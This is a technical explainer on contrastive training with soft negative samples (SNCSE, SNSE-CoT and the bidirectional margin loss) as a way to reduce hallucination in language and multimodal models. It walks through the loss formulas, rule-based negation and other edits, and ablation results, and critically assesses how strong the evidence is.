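# Contrastive learning with soft negative samples for reducing hallucination in language and multimodal models

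## Why fluent models state false things and what contrastive training adds

Contrastive learning with soft negatives trains language models, and models that handle both images and text, to distinguish a correct text from a near copy with a different meaning. The near copy, called a soft negative, might have one number, direction or name changed, or a "not" added. Researchers hope this training will reduce hallucination, the tendency of models to produce fluent but false statements. The method in the strict sense comes from two papers. *SNCSE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced it for comparing the meanings of sentences. *Enhancing Semantics in Multimodal Chain of Thought via Soft Negative Sampling* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied it, under the name SNSE-CoT, to a model that answers science questions about pictures. Most of the direct evidence on hallucination comes from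 a larger body of work that trains on the same kind of text under the name "hard negatives".

### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is generated content that is false, or that the input (an image, a document, a question) does not support. Definitions differ on borderline cases. *OmniHallu* (2026) counts any claim that the input contradicts or fails to support. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) counts only claims that are false against a stated reference, and sets unknowable ones aside. In its opening example, a model reads a passage that puts Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a user asks where he lives. If the model answers that Holmes is fictional and has no address, a summarisation researcher might call the answer a hallucination, while a researcher working on general question answering might not. A figure like "40% fewer hallucinations"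 therefore means little without knowing what the checkers compared the text against.

Liu and colleagues give a text example, an invented news story in which TechCorp reports quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion and misses analysts' expectations. The model's summary has the correct company, quarter and revenue but reverses the part a reader would act on, with TechCorp exceeding expectations.

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) give a visual example in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*. They showed LLaVA, an open vision-language model, a photograph of a motorcycle with no rider and asked for the rider's gender. LLaVA answered that the rider was a woman, and a version trained on better data answered that the rider was a man. In *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) sort such errors into invented objects, wrong attributes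 (such as the wrong colour for blossoms) and wrong relations between objects that are in the image.

Many of the results in this field come from three tests. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced POPE, which tests models with yes/no questions about whether an object is in a picture. Half of the questions are about absent objects, which the testers pick at random, from the most common objects, or from objects that often appear with those in the picture. Early models failed by answering "yes" too often. LLaVA, for example, said "yes" to about 95% of the questions with randomly picked objects, so it scored barely above chance.

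MMHal-Bench, from Sun and colleagues, has 96 open-ended image questions of eight types. GPT-4 grades each reply against a human answer and a list of what the image contains. Sun and colleagues warn that short or evasive replies can score well.

*QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) scores a summary by generating questions from both the summary and its source and using them to check each text against the other. It doesn't need a human-written reference summary, but it also penalizes summaries for omitting important information, so changes in the score don't reflect hallucination alone.

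### Next-token training and the one-word error

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. In ordinary training it receives correct text, and the training procedure adjusts it to give each token a higher probability after the tokens before it. The quantity to minimise is the negative log-likelihood:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

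Here $x$ is the input, $y_1,\dots,y_N$ are the tokens of the correct text, $y_{<i}$ are the tokens before position $i$, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Only correct text appears in the formula. *Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) rewrites this loss as a reward scheme and finds that every wrong token gets a reward of exactly zero. Wrong tokens lose probability only because all the probabilities must add up to one. *CLIFF* (Cao and Wang, 2021) concludes that a summarisation model trained this way is not guaranteed to distinguish correct summaries from incorrect ones.

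Zheng and colleagues illustrate the problem with a question that shows two magnets and asks whether they attract or repel. The model writes a rationale (its reasoning) and then an answer. In the correct rationale, one magnet's north pole is closest to the other's south pole, so they attract. Changing "north" to "south" makes the rationale lead to the wrong answer, "repel". Yet the false rationale can have an extremely low negative log-likelihood, which means the model assigns it a very high probability.

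Here is a made-up example of how easily this happens. Suppose the rationale has sixteen words, and the model gives fifteen of them a probability of 0.95 each in both the true and false versions. For the remaining word, it gives the true "north" 0.45 and the false "south" 0.50. The negative log-probabilities then add up to 1.57 for the true text and 1.46 for the false text, so the false text is slightly more probable. The difference is less than 0.01 per word.

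Training on the true text gives a loss of 0.80 at that position. The loss would be the same if the model had preferred "nearest" to "closest" by the same odds, even though that slip wouldn't change the meaning and this one makes the answer wrong. Next-token training does make "north" more likely, and with enough labelled pictures of magnets it may correct the error, but nothing in the loss marks this position as the important one.

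Real hallucinations seem to follow the magnet pattern, with few wrong words but many wrong answers. In *BALTO*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) had the open model Qwen3-8B answer financial questions from documents and found that hallucinated tokens made up 2.77% of a response on average, with a median of 1.87%. But when they sampled eight answers to each question, 94.7% of the groups contained at least one hallucinated answer. These percentages come from one fairly small model on one benchmark full of figures, so they probably don't transfer. According to *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026), a model may spread its probability for the right answer over several spellings ("Saint", "St"), so that a wrong answer with a single dominant token ends up with the highest probability.

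Models also state false things for other reasons, some of which limit what any contrastive method can do. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model three times for Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known, and got three different wrong dates. They prove that such errors arise even from error-free training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, one should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training. Most benchmarks make this worse by rewarding a guess over "I don't know".

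Models also tend to produce common things in place of rare ones. In the captions that Li, Du and colleagues examined, about half of the hallucinated objects in an image were among the ten most frequent objects in the dataset. Models reproduce noise in their training data too. *Hallucination in Multimodal Foundation Models* (Guo, Lan and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model fitted to machine-written captions will reproduce the hallucinations in them.

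Training a model on false birthdays will not teach it a birthday it has hardly seen. The magnet is a better target for this training, because the evidence is in the picture and the model only has to use it. Kalai and colleagues show that a model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice its error rate on the yes/no question of whether a given text is valid. This gives a reason to try training on false texts, which targets that question. However, the result is a lower bound, so reducing errors on the yes/no question makes a lower rate of false output possible but does not guarantee it.

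### Comparing whole texts

Contrastive learning scores whole items against one another. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns each text or image into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Cosine similarity then measures how closely two embeddings $u$ and $v$ point in the same direction:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite). Training uses an item called the anchor, a positive that should end up close to it, and some negatives that should end up far from it. For sentences, the positive may be a paraphrase or the same sentence encoded again with small random disturbances inside the encoder.

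The standard loss is InfoNCE, from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). For an anchor embedding $h$, a positive $h^+$ and $K$ negatives $h_1^-,\dots,h_K^-$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}} = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(h,h^+)/\tau}}{e^{\cos(h,h^+)/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\cos(h,h_j^-)/\tau}}$$

The fraction is the probability of picking the positive, as in a multiple-choice test, and the loss is small when that probability is near one. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much differences in similarity matter, and a low value magnifies small ones. At $\tau = 0.05$, an option whose similarity is 0.1 higher than another's is about seven times as probable. Unlike next-token training, InfoNCE explicitly includes whole wrong texts, in the second term of the denominator, and the encoder has to rank them below the right one. How much it learns depends on which wrong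 texts are used.

### Why random negatives teach so little

The negatives are usually the other examples in the batch, the group that the model processes together. Using them requires no extra encoding, since their embeddings are already computed. But they are also very easy to tell apart from the correct match. A sentence about magnets shares almost no words with a random sentence from Wikipedia, so an encoder can reject the random one on vocabulary alone.

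Wang and colleagues measured the result on an encoder that had trained with InfoNCE only. For random pairs of sentences, similarities peaked at about 0.38. For a sentence and its own negation they peaked at about 0.98, where an identical sentence would score 1. Put those peaks into the formula, with the batch of 256 and the temperature of 0.05 from the same paper. Relative to the positive's weight of 1, each random sentence weighs about 0.000004, and all 255 of them together weigh about 0.001. The loss is then also about 0.001, and there is next to nothing left to learn. Add the negation as one more negative and it alone weighs 0.67, which lifts the loss to about 0.51, some five hundred times higher. (This is rough, since real similarities scatter around their peaks.)

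Wang and colleagues call the underlying fault feature suppression, a term they take from vision research for when a model relies on an easy cue at the expense of the one that matters. In this case, the model relies on shared wording at the expense of meaning. Ordinary contrastive training encourages this because the positive has nearly the same words as the anchor, while the negatives have different ones. The resulting encoder overrates the similarity of near copies that differ in meaning and underrates that of paraphrases with few words in common.

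These measurements concern encoders that compare sentences. Separate evidence is needed to show that confusing a sentence with its negation also leads a model to write false sentences. Zheng and colleagues made this connection with the magnet rationale, reasoning that a generator whose internal representations barely separate "north" from "south" will easily produce either.

### Soft negatives and hard negatives

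The obvious remedy is to include near copies of the positive among the negatives, and many researchers have done so. They mostly call these hard negatives, a broad term for any negative that is difficult to tell from the positive. *Text Transformations in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2022) reviews methods that search a dataset for items close to the anchor. Other researchers write the negatives themselves. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) uses texts with high word overlap and contradictory meaning as hard negatives. Cao and Wang take a summary about an owl found emaciated in Flintshire and change the location to Bettisfield to make a negative.

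All of these could serve as soft negatives in Wang and colleagues' sense. The same text can be an ordinary negative or a soft one, depending on how far the loss pushes it away. InfoNCE sets no limit, because its loss keeps falling as the negative moves away. The push weakens with distance, but only late. In the example above, a near copy at a similarity of 0.7 would still outweigh the 255 random sentences combined. A soft-negative loss stops pushing once the positive's similarity exceeds the near copy's by a set margin.

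The argument for limiting how far training pushes a near copy away is that the copy is similar to the original. "Tom and Jerry did not become good friends" contradicts the sentence without the "not", but it concerns the same pair and the same friendship, and an embedding that puts it as far away as a sentence about tax law loses that similarity. *SDA* (2022) makes this argument for negated sentences and uses a margin to loosen the loss for them. Some evidence supports it. When Wang and colleagues treated negations as ordinary negatives, their encoder did worse on standard tests of sentence similarity than when they left the negations out. The same may not hold for models that generate text, and many of the hard-negative methods that work on hallucination push negatives away without any limit.

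The term "soft negative" is hard to use for searching the literature. It also has unrelated uses, such as a negative with a graded label, where a partly matching item counts as 0.3 of a match instead of 0. Papers that use it this way may involve no edited text, and many papers that train on the kind of sentence in the magnet example never use the term.

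## Writing soft negatives by editing correct text

The easiest way to get a soft negative is to edit a correct text by rule, since nobody has to label anything. SNCSE and SNSE-CoT make their negatives this way, while many hard-negative methods use a language model to write or sample them. But a rule operates only on the words, so there is no check on whether the edit made the text false.

### Negating a sentence

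Wang and colleagues use only one kind of edit, negation. Their program runs each sentence through spaCy, a software library for analysing grammar. SpaCy identifies each word's part of speech and stem, and builds a dependency tree showing how the words depend on each other. In "Tom and Jerry became good friends", the tree shows that the main verb is "became", and its stem is "become". Putting "not" in front of "became" would be ungrammatical, because English negates a past-tense verb like this with "did not" plus the stem. The program therefore produces "Tom and Jerry did not become good friends".

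The program only adds explicit negation words. Wang and colleagues leave out antonyms, although these can also change the meaning, as in "Tom and Jerry became bad friends." One likely reason is that nearly every sentence has a verb to negate, while many have no word with a clear opposite. Their published script generates the negations before training. They trained on a million sentences from English Wikipedia in one pass.

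After training, the encoder still made large errors on opposites that contain no "not". Wang and colleagues ranked the 4,927 sentence pairs in one similarity test from least to most similar. "Ferrets are climbing up a shelf" and "Ferrets are climbing down from a shelf" ranked 1,129th by human ratings but 4,615th by the encoder. The gap was even larger for "A person is kicking a monkey" and "A monkey is kicking a person", which ranked 1,140th by human ratings and 4,869th by the encoder. These are the worst errors on the test, not typical ones, and one of the worst pairs on another test did contain "not". Still, they are what you'd expect from an encoder that has learned more about the word "not" than about contradiction in general.

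Wang, Zhi and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Sentence Representation Learning with Syntactically Aligned Negative Samples*, make a similar criticism, arguing that a negative differing only in its negation word can't teach an encoder the subtler ways in which wording changes meaning. They instead keep the sentence structure and have a small language model replace content words, so that a quick brown fox jumping over a lazy dog becomes a big brown cat flying over rushing water. Adding these negatives to SNCSE raised its average score by a modest 0.2 to 1.0 points, depending on the encoder. On short phrases, the method sometimes produced strings of punctuation.

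### Five edits to a science rationale

A science rationale can contain errors other than a misplaced "not", so Zheng and colleagues use five edits. In an invented example to illustrate them, a map shows two boats that left the same dock, and the question asks which is now farther north. The rationale begins with a lecture, which gives general background: "A compass rose shows directions on a map. North is usually at the top." The explanation follows: "The red boat sailed 8 kilometres north. The blue boat sailed 5 kilometres north. The red boat is farther north of the dock."

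| Edit | Rule | Edited sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Add a negation word, using spaCy's analysis | The red boat is **not** farther north of the dock. |
| Number | Swap a number for a random one with as many digits | The red boat sailed **3** kilometres north. |
| Orientation | Swap a direction for its opposite | The red boat sailed 8 kilometres **south**. |
| Unit | Swap a unit for another of the same kind | The red boat sailed 8 **metres** north. |
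| Answer option | Swap the correct option for another one | The **blue** boat is farther north of the dock. |

Each edit changes only one randomly chosen place in the rationale. In every epoch (a full pass through the training data), the program makes five new negatives for each rationale, one with each edit.

When an edit has nothing to change, the program negates a sentence instead, so a rationale with no numbers, directions or units gets several negations. If the rationale is empty, the negative is the word "Not".

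The program edits the explanation before the lecture because the explanation contains the reasoning for this question. Changing "North is usually at the top" would make the lecture wrong but leave the sentences about the boats correct.

### Why the edits should be small, varied and important

Zheng and colleagues give three principles for a good soft negative and justify each with a picture of the embedding space. The correct rationale is a point in this space, and other texts with the same meaning lie in a region around it. Training should move the model's generated rationale towards the correct one and away from the soft negatives.

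The edit has to change key information. Otherwise, the supposed negative is another correct text, inside the region where the generated rationale should end up, and pushing the rationale away from it can push the rationale out of that region.

The edit should also be small, although longer texts allow more changes. A heavily edited text is far from the correct one and, like a random sentence, has a negligible effect as a negative.

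There should also be many negatives, varied at random. If they all lie on one side of the correct rationale, they all push the generated rationale in the same direction, and it can drift past the correct one and out of the region on the other side. Negatives spread evenly around the correct rationale would keep the generated one near the middle.

The last argument is weaker in a real embedding space. Surrounding a point in $d$ dimensions takes at least $d+1$ other points, and embeddings like these typically have hundreds of dimensions, so five negatives are too few. When Zheng and colleagues plotted the embeddings of ten examples in two dimensions, most of the soft negatives were spread fairly evenly around the correct texts, but some sat on one side or far away. In the worst cases the generated rationale ended up far from the correct region, which they attribute to a push from the soft negatives.

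### Removing one edit at a time

Zheng and colleagues removed the edits one by one from their 223-million-parameter base model to see which ones matter. After each removal, they measured the model's accuracy on ScienceQA, a collection of school science questions with 4,241 in the test set. The last column below converts each drop in accuracy into a number of questions.

| Version | Accuracy | Fewer correct answers |
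|---|---|---|
| All five edits | 87.46% | – |
| Without number edits | 87.12% | 14 |
| Without orientation edits | 86.23% | 52 |
| Without unit edits | 86.03% | 61 |
| Without option edits | 85.69% | 75 |
| Same negatives in every epoch | 85.57% | 80 |

A difference of fourteen questions is too small to show that number edits do anything, because another random seed could easily shift the score by that much. Zheng and colleagues also concluded that these edits did little for the model's grasp of numbers. The boat example suggests one reason. A random edit can replace the 8 with any of nine other digits, and three of them (6, 7 and 9) leave the red boat ahead. In those cases the sentence is false but the answer is still right.

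Option edits matter most among the four, probably because they put a wrong answer into the rationale that a second model then uses to choose the answer.

The four single-edit drops add up to 4.77 points, but the full method beats the earlier model it builds on by only 2.55, so the drops don't measure separate contributions. Either the edits work better together or a good part of the differences is noise. The contribution of negation, the most basic edit, is unknown because no version leaves it out. All of these figures measure answer accuracy, not the number of false statements in the rationales.

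Reusing the same negatives in every epoch hurt more than removing any one kind of edit. Zheng and colleagues take this as support for making negatives varied and random, but memorisation is a simpler explanation that doesn't involve geometry. Training ran for up to 20 epochs, and a model that sees the same five wrong texts each time can memorise them. SNCSE avoids this problem by training for only one epoch.

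The evidence for keeping edits small is much weaker. Compared with one change per negative, two changes lowered accuracy by 0.59 points, three raised it by 0.08, and changing everything possible raised it by 0.17. If small edits were important, changing everything should have done worst. Zheng and colleagues suggest that most rationales have few places to edit, so even making every possible change doesn't alter the text much. If so, the experiment didn't really test whether small edits work better.

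### How rule-made negatives fail

**Some edited texts are still true.** *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the caption "a man and a child sitting on a sofa". Replacing "child" with "girl" may leave it correct, since the child may be a girl. *FineGen* (2026) gives the example of changing a happy dog to a playful dog. Swapping answer options can fail in the same way. Suppose a question asks whether a duck or a dog lays eggs, and the explanation mentions that a duck has two eyes. Replacing "duck" with "dog" there produces another true sentence, and training then pushes the model away from it.

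Negating a true statement makes it false, but adding "not" to a text doesn't always negate its claim. In *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, Seo, Moon and Lim (2025) had GPT-4o add one "not" to each text to make true texts false and false texts true. One answer went from "American" to "American, not British", which still claims the same nationality. They kept a text only if three further runs of GPT-4o all approved it. In the part of the data that they didn't trim for balance, 288 of 400 texts passed, so 28% failed. This shows that negating a text is harder than it looks, but the figure doesn't carry over to spaCy rules because it comes from a strict check on a somewhat different task.

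*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* describes another failure. The original sentence said that the Red Cross had reported 400 dead and that Mexican officials disputed this. GPT-3.5 turned it into "400 were not dead", which doesn't contradict the original because the original doesn't establish who was right.

Some edits change a detail that doesn't matter, such as having the boat sail 7 kilometres instead of 8. Most edits to a lecture would do the same. *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (2026) examined negatives that language models wrote for training search systems. The useful ones stayed on topic but got a specific fact wrong, such as the entity or the time. The poor ones were vague, drifted off topic or followed a visible template.

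If edited text sounds odd, a model can reject it without using the picture or working out what the text means. Hsieh and colleagues found this problem in tests where a model chooses between a correct caption and a rule-made negative, such as "The grass is eating the horse". On nine of ten tasks, two text-only models, one that scores plausibility and one that scores grammar, beat the best of 17 versions of CLIP, a model that matches images to captions.

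The same weakness affects training. Hsieh and colleagues took models trained on rule-made negatives and retested them on captions without these traces. They found that the earlier tests had hugely overstated the improvement. Changing a number so that water boils at 738 °C creates the same problem, because a model can reject the claim from memory.

The ways to reduce these failures all make negatives more work to produce. *FineGen* checks every negative against the image. *HNC* (2026) builds captions from a structured list of the objects in an image and their relations, with rules against ambiguous captions like "the sheep that is to the right of the sheep". It also samples replacement words as often as they occur in correct captions, so that a model can't identify a negative from a word like "purple". Hsieh and colleagues had ChatGPT write the negatives and people check them. They then kept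 a subset in which the negative sounded more natural than the correct caption as often as it sounded less natural.

They avoided all negation because a model can identify the negative caption by its "no" or "not". SNCSE has this problem because all its soft negatives are negated sentences. SNSE-CoT is less affected, since four of its five edits don't add a "not", but its fallback reintroduces some negations.

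### Negation as a training signal

Language models handle negation badly, which could be a reason to train on it or to distrust it. Seo and colleagues had four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters judge whether their texts were hallucinations, before and after adding "not". Llama-3-8B's score on dialogue fell from 78% to 45%, where guessing would give 50%. Across the three Llama and Mistral models, results got worse in 17 of 18 comparisons. Worked examples, step-by-step reasoning and edits to the models' stored knowledge didn't reliably fix the problem.

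The models tended to treat "not" as a sign that a text was false. On the largest group of tasks, they correctly accepted 75% fewer true texts after negation and correctly rejected 21% more false ones. The test itself may explain part of this. One supposedly faithful answer to the question of which male actor starred in *The Messenger* is that Michael Sheen did not star in it. That is true but doesn't answer the question, so a model could reasonably mark it down.

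Larger and newer models also have trouble with negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions that models had answered correctly and negated them, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer 52% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 about 40%. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that accuracy was also very different when the same negation was written as a prefix (such as "un-") instead of the word "not".

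The models do respond to the "not", however. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six open models prompts like "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and compared the scores of a right and a wrong next word. The right word scored higher for only 45% to 58% of the negated prompts, against 92% to 97% without the negation. Adding "not" shifted the scores in the right direction at least 95% of the time, but often not far enough to put the right word ahead. Switching off some of the later attention layers, which carry information between words, raised accuracy by 8 to 21 points.

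This is encouraging for negation as a training signal. A contrastive loss labels the negated text as wrong, so the model doesn't need to understand "not" beforehand. Training can also strengthen something already inside the model. But the easiest way to satisfy the loss may be to treat "not" as a sign of falsehood, the bias that Seo and colleagues found. That would be a problem because many true scientific statements contain "not".

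In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, the earlier model wrote "Animals cannot their food by digesting other organisms", and SNSE-CoT correctly wrote "get" instead of "cannot". A model that had only learned to avoid negation would make the same correction. But SNSE-CoT also kept the true sentence "Animal cells cannot make their own food" just before it, so it wasn't avoiding all negation, at least in this example.

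A model can learn to avoid an answer without learning what to say instead, as Yoon and colleagues found when they trained the open model Gemma 3-12B on negated questions with several losses. Two of these push down the original answer: unlikelihood training, and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which widens the lead of a preferred answer over a rejected one. Both made the model change its answer almost every time, but only 54% of the new answers with unlikelihood training and 43% with DPO were the right kind of thing, such as a city when the question asked for a city. Before training, nearly 100% were. A loss that required a bigger margin when the model had been more confident raised the share of changed answers from 58% to 97% and kept them in the right category. The experiment used negated questions rather than soft negatives, so the comparison with SNSE-CoT is indirect.

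For encoders, varied negation seems to work better than a rule that adds "not". *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* had GPT-3.5 negate each sentence in four ways, including ones without "not", such as calling a flying plane "non-flying" or "grounded". In the test, an encoder had to match two queries that differ in a negation to the right documents, and guessing would score 25%. An encoder trained mostly on rule-made negations scored 18%. The same base encoder scored 36% after training on the varied negations, and 41% when the training also used hedged sentences (with words like "probably") as positives.

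Despite the gain, training on the varied negations alone lowered the encoder's score on ordinary search tasks from 48 to 31. This training treated the negations as hard negatives, with no limit on how far the loss pushed them away, so the drop may come from the loss and not from the negations.

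## The bidirectional margin loss

Wang and colleagues designed the bidirectional margin loss (BML) for SNCSE to move soft negatives, which are near copies of the original, a limited distance away from it. The loss sets an interval for the difference between the positive's similarity to the original (the anchor) and the soft negative's. While the difference is inside this interval, the loss is zero and has no effect on training.

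### The formula and three cases

Write $h$ for the anchor's embedding, $h^+$ for the positive's and $h^\#$ for the soft negative's. Then

$$D = \cos(h,h^\#) - \cos(h,h^+)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BML}} = \text{ReLU}(D+\alpha) + \text{ReLU}(-D-\beta)$$

ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. $D$ is below zero when the encoder rates the positive as more similar than the soft negative, as it should. The smallest acceptable gap is $\alpha$ and the largest is $\beta$, so the loss is zero when $D$ lies between $-\beta$ and $-\alpha$. Wang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1 and $\beta$ to 0.3. Here are three made-up cases with those settings:

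| Positive | Soft negative | $D$ | Loss | What training does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.93 | −0.02 | 0.08 | Widens the gap |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | −0.15 | 0 | Nothing |
| 0.95 | 0.55 | −0.40 | 0.10 | Narrows the gap |

The gradient, which determines how hard training pushes, has only three possible values:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{BML}}}{\partial \cos(h,h^\#)} = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } D > -\alpha \\ 0 & \text{if } -\beta < D < -\alpha \\ -1 & \text{if } D < -\beta \end{cases}$$

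The gradient for the positive's similarity has the same size as the soft negative's but the opposite sign. Training moves against the gradient, so a soft negative with a similarity of 0.93 moves away from the anchor while the positive moves closer. The push is as strong at a gap of 0.09 as at zero, and then it stops.

When the gap is too wide, the loss falls if the soft negative moves closer, but also, undesirably, if the positive moves away. SNCSE trains with InfoNCE at the same time, which pulls the positive back.

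Setting $\beta$ to 2 removes the outer limit. Cosine similarities run from −1 to 1, so $D$ can't go below −2 and the $\beta$ term is always zero. What remains is a one-sided margin loss, often called the triplet loss because it compares an anchor, a positive and a negative:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{triplet}} = \max\big(0,\; \alpha + \cos(h,h^\#) - \cos(h,h^+)\big)$$

The triplet loss is older than BML and still in use. *Learning Paraphrastic Sentence Embeddings from Back-Translated Bitext* (2017) used it to train on paraphrases, with the most similar other sentence in the batch as the negative. *Task-Conditional Flow Matching for Balanced Multilingual Text Embedding Adaptation* (2026) applies it to hard negatives. The triplet loss treats the first two cases in the table the same way BML does, but in the last case it would leave the soft negative at 0.55.

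Zheng and colleagues use BML inside a model that writes text, averaging it over all the soft negatives of a rationale.

### How hard InfoNCE pushes a near copy

InfoNCE also pushes negatives away, but how hard it pushes each one depends on the other candidates. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) write out the gradient in *HNCSE*. Each negative gets a push of $p/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the temperature and $p$ is the softmax probability of picking that negative instead of the positive.

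Suppose the temperature is 0.05, the positive has a similarity of 1.0, the soft negative has 0.9, and the 255 other sentences in the batch have 0.3 each.

| Text | Weight relative to the positive | Share of the softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1 | 88% |
| Soft negative | 0.135 | 12% |
| 255 other sentences together | 0.0002 | 0.02% |

The bidirectional margin loss (BML) stops pushing the soft negative away from the anchor once the encoder has separated it from the positive by 0.1. InfoNCE would keep pushing at that point, and over 99% of its push away from the anchor would go to the soft negative.

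SNCSE therefore keeps the soft negatives out of InfoNCE and gives them a separate term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SNCSE}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BML}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ is only 0.001 for encoders built on BERT and 0.0005 for those built on RoBERTa. (BERT is a 2018 language model that many sentence encoders start from, and RoBERTa is a variant of it.) In the illustration, InfoNCE would push the soft negative with a strength of 0.12/0.05, or about 2.4, while BML would push it with a strength of at most 0.001. So SNCSE both limits how far a near copy moves and pushes it over two thousand times more gently than InfoNCE would, which makes its main experiment harder to interpret.

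### What SNCSE tested

For each training sentence, the positive has the same words, and the soft negative is a negation of the sentence generated by rules. Wang and colleagues put the three texts into different prompts, which are templates with a masked word. The embedding is the encoder's internal representation of the masked word after it passes through one more small network. InfoNCE compares the positive with the rest of the batch, and BML compares it with the soft negative. No term compares the soft negative with the rest of the batch, because they thought the right relationship between them was unclear.

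They trained on the million Wikipedia sentences with a batch size of 256 for the base encoders and 128 for the large ones. Every 125 steps they scored the encoder on a development set of human-rated sentence pairs, and kept the version that scored best. This selection, from about 31 versions for a base encoder, relies on human ratings even though the training itself needs none.

The test consists of seven collections with 18,850 sentence pairs in total. People rated each pair's similarity from 0 to 5. The encoder's cosine similarities only have to put the pairs in the same order, which Spearman's correlation measures:

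$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n^3-n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs and $d_i$ is the difference between a pair's rank by human ratings and its rank by the encoder. Perfect agreement gives 1, which papers usually report as 100.

Wang and colleagues trained the BERT-base encoder in four ways, changing only how the loss treats the negations:

| Treatment of the negated sentence | Average correlation |
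|---|---|
| Soft negative, with BML | 78.97 |
| Left out | 78.21 |
| Positive | 77.11 |
| Ordinary negative in InfoNCE | 74.37 |

On this test, treating negations as ordinary negatives scores 3.8 points lower than not using them at all, and lower even than training the encoder to treat a sentence and its negation as having the same meaning. Feature suppression may be part of the reason. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026) notes that contrastive training favours whatever feature lowers the loss most easily. If the encoder is pushed very strongly to separate a sentence from its negation, it could end up organising its embeddings around the added negation word.

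But the table doesn't show that BML does better because of its margins. The negations used as ordinary negatives lacked both the margins and the small weight. A fairer comparison would have kept the negations in InfoNCE and reduced their weight.

### Where the improvement comes from

BML raised the average for all four encoders, by 0.57 to 1.45 points. Breaking the results down by test shows a much less even picture, because one test, SICK-R, accounts for at least half of the gain each time:

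| Encoder | Without BML | With BML | Gain on SICK-R | Mean gain on the other six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 78.21 | 78.97 | 4.13 | 0.19 |
| BERT-large | 79.62 | 80.19 | 3.42 | 0.08 |
| RoBERTa-base | 78.36 | 79.23 | 3.10 | 0.50 |
| RoBERTa-large | 80.32 | 81.77 | 5.33 | 0.80 |

Many sentence pairs in SICK-R, which includes the climbing ferrets and the kicked monkey, share nearly all their words. An encoder that relies on wording should do worst on such pairs, so the pattern fits the explanation that Wang and colleagues give for their method. For BERT, BML makes almost no difference on the other tests. On STS12, all four encoders did slightly worse with BML.

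The gains in average score are small enough for chance to matter, and Wang and colleagues used a single random seed throughout. When Wang, Zhi and colleagues retrained SNCSE with its original settings, their four encoders scored 0.3 to 1.4 points lower than the published ones. Their RoBERTa-base encoder reached 77.84, below the 78.36 that the original paper reports *without* BML. They didn't retrain a version without BML, so BML might still improve on a lower baseline. I trust the SICK-R result more than the averages because it is large and appears with every encoder.

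SNCSE's lead over earlier encoders also comes more from the prompts than from the soft negatives. SimCSE, the standard method that encodes each sentence twice without prompts, scores 76.25 with BERT-base. SNCSE scores 78.21 without BML, and BML adds another 0.76. *Clustering-Aware Negative Sampling for Unsupervised Sentence Representation* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2023) lists a score of 78.54 for PromptBERT, an encoder that uses prompts but no soft negatives.

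BML also moved sentences away from their negations. Across 5,000 sentences from the tests, the peak similarity between a sentence and its negation fell from 0.98 to about 0.90, while similarity between random pairs hardly changed. The typical gap is now 0.10, exactly $\alpha$, as expected from the gradient, which stops pushing the pair apart at that point.

The shift from 0.98 to 0.90 looks less impressive next to SimCSE, whose peak was at 0.93 without soft negatives. Most of the improvement therefore corrects a problem that SimCSE had to a lesser degree.

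None of these experiments measures hallucination, since SNCSE only produces embeddings and generates no text.

### Choosing the margins

Wang and colleagues varied all three settings and found that $\alpha$ mattered most. A value of 0.1 gave the best results whatever the other two were. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, raising $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.4 improved results slightly, but raising it to 2, which removes the outer limit, made them clearly worse. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, results got worse as $\beta$ increased. The weight $\lambda$ also had a large effect.

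They take the drop at $\beta = 2$ as a sign that the outer limit is useful. This is the only direct evidence for making the loss two-sided, and it is a bit puzzling, because if most negations stop at a gap of 0.1, few should reach 0.3, and a limit there should rarely have any effect. BML never pushes a pair that far. InfoNCE might, since it rearranges the whole space as it spreads other sentences apart, and the limit could pull back pairs that drift past it. The drop could also be partly noise from single training runs.

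Deng and colleagues later used BML for a different purpose. They group the sentences in a batch by similarity and treat those in the same group as possible false negatives, which are too close in meaning to push away like the rest. BML keeps them slightly less similar to the anchor than the positive is. Their method uses no edited text.

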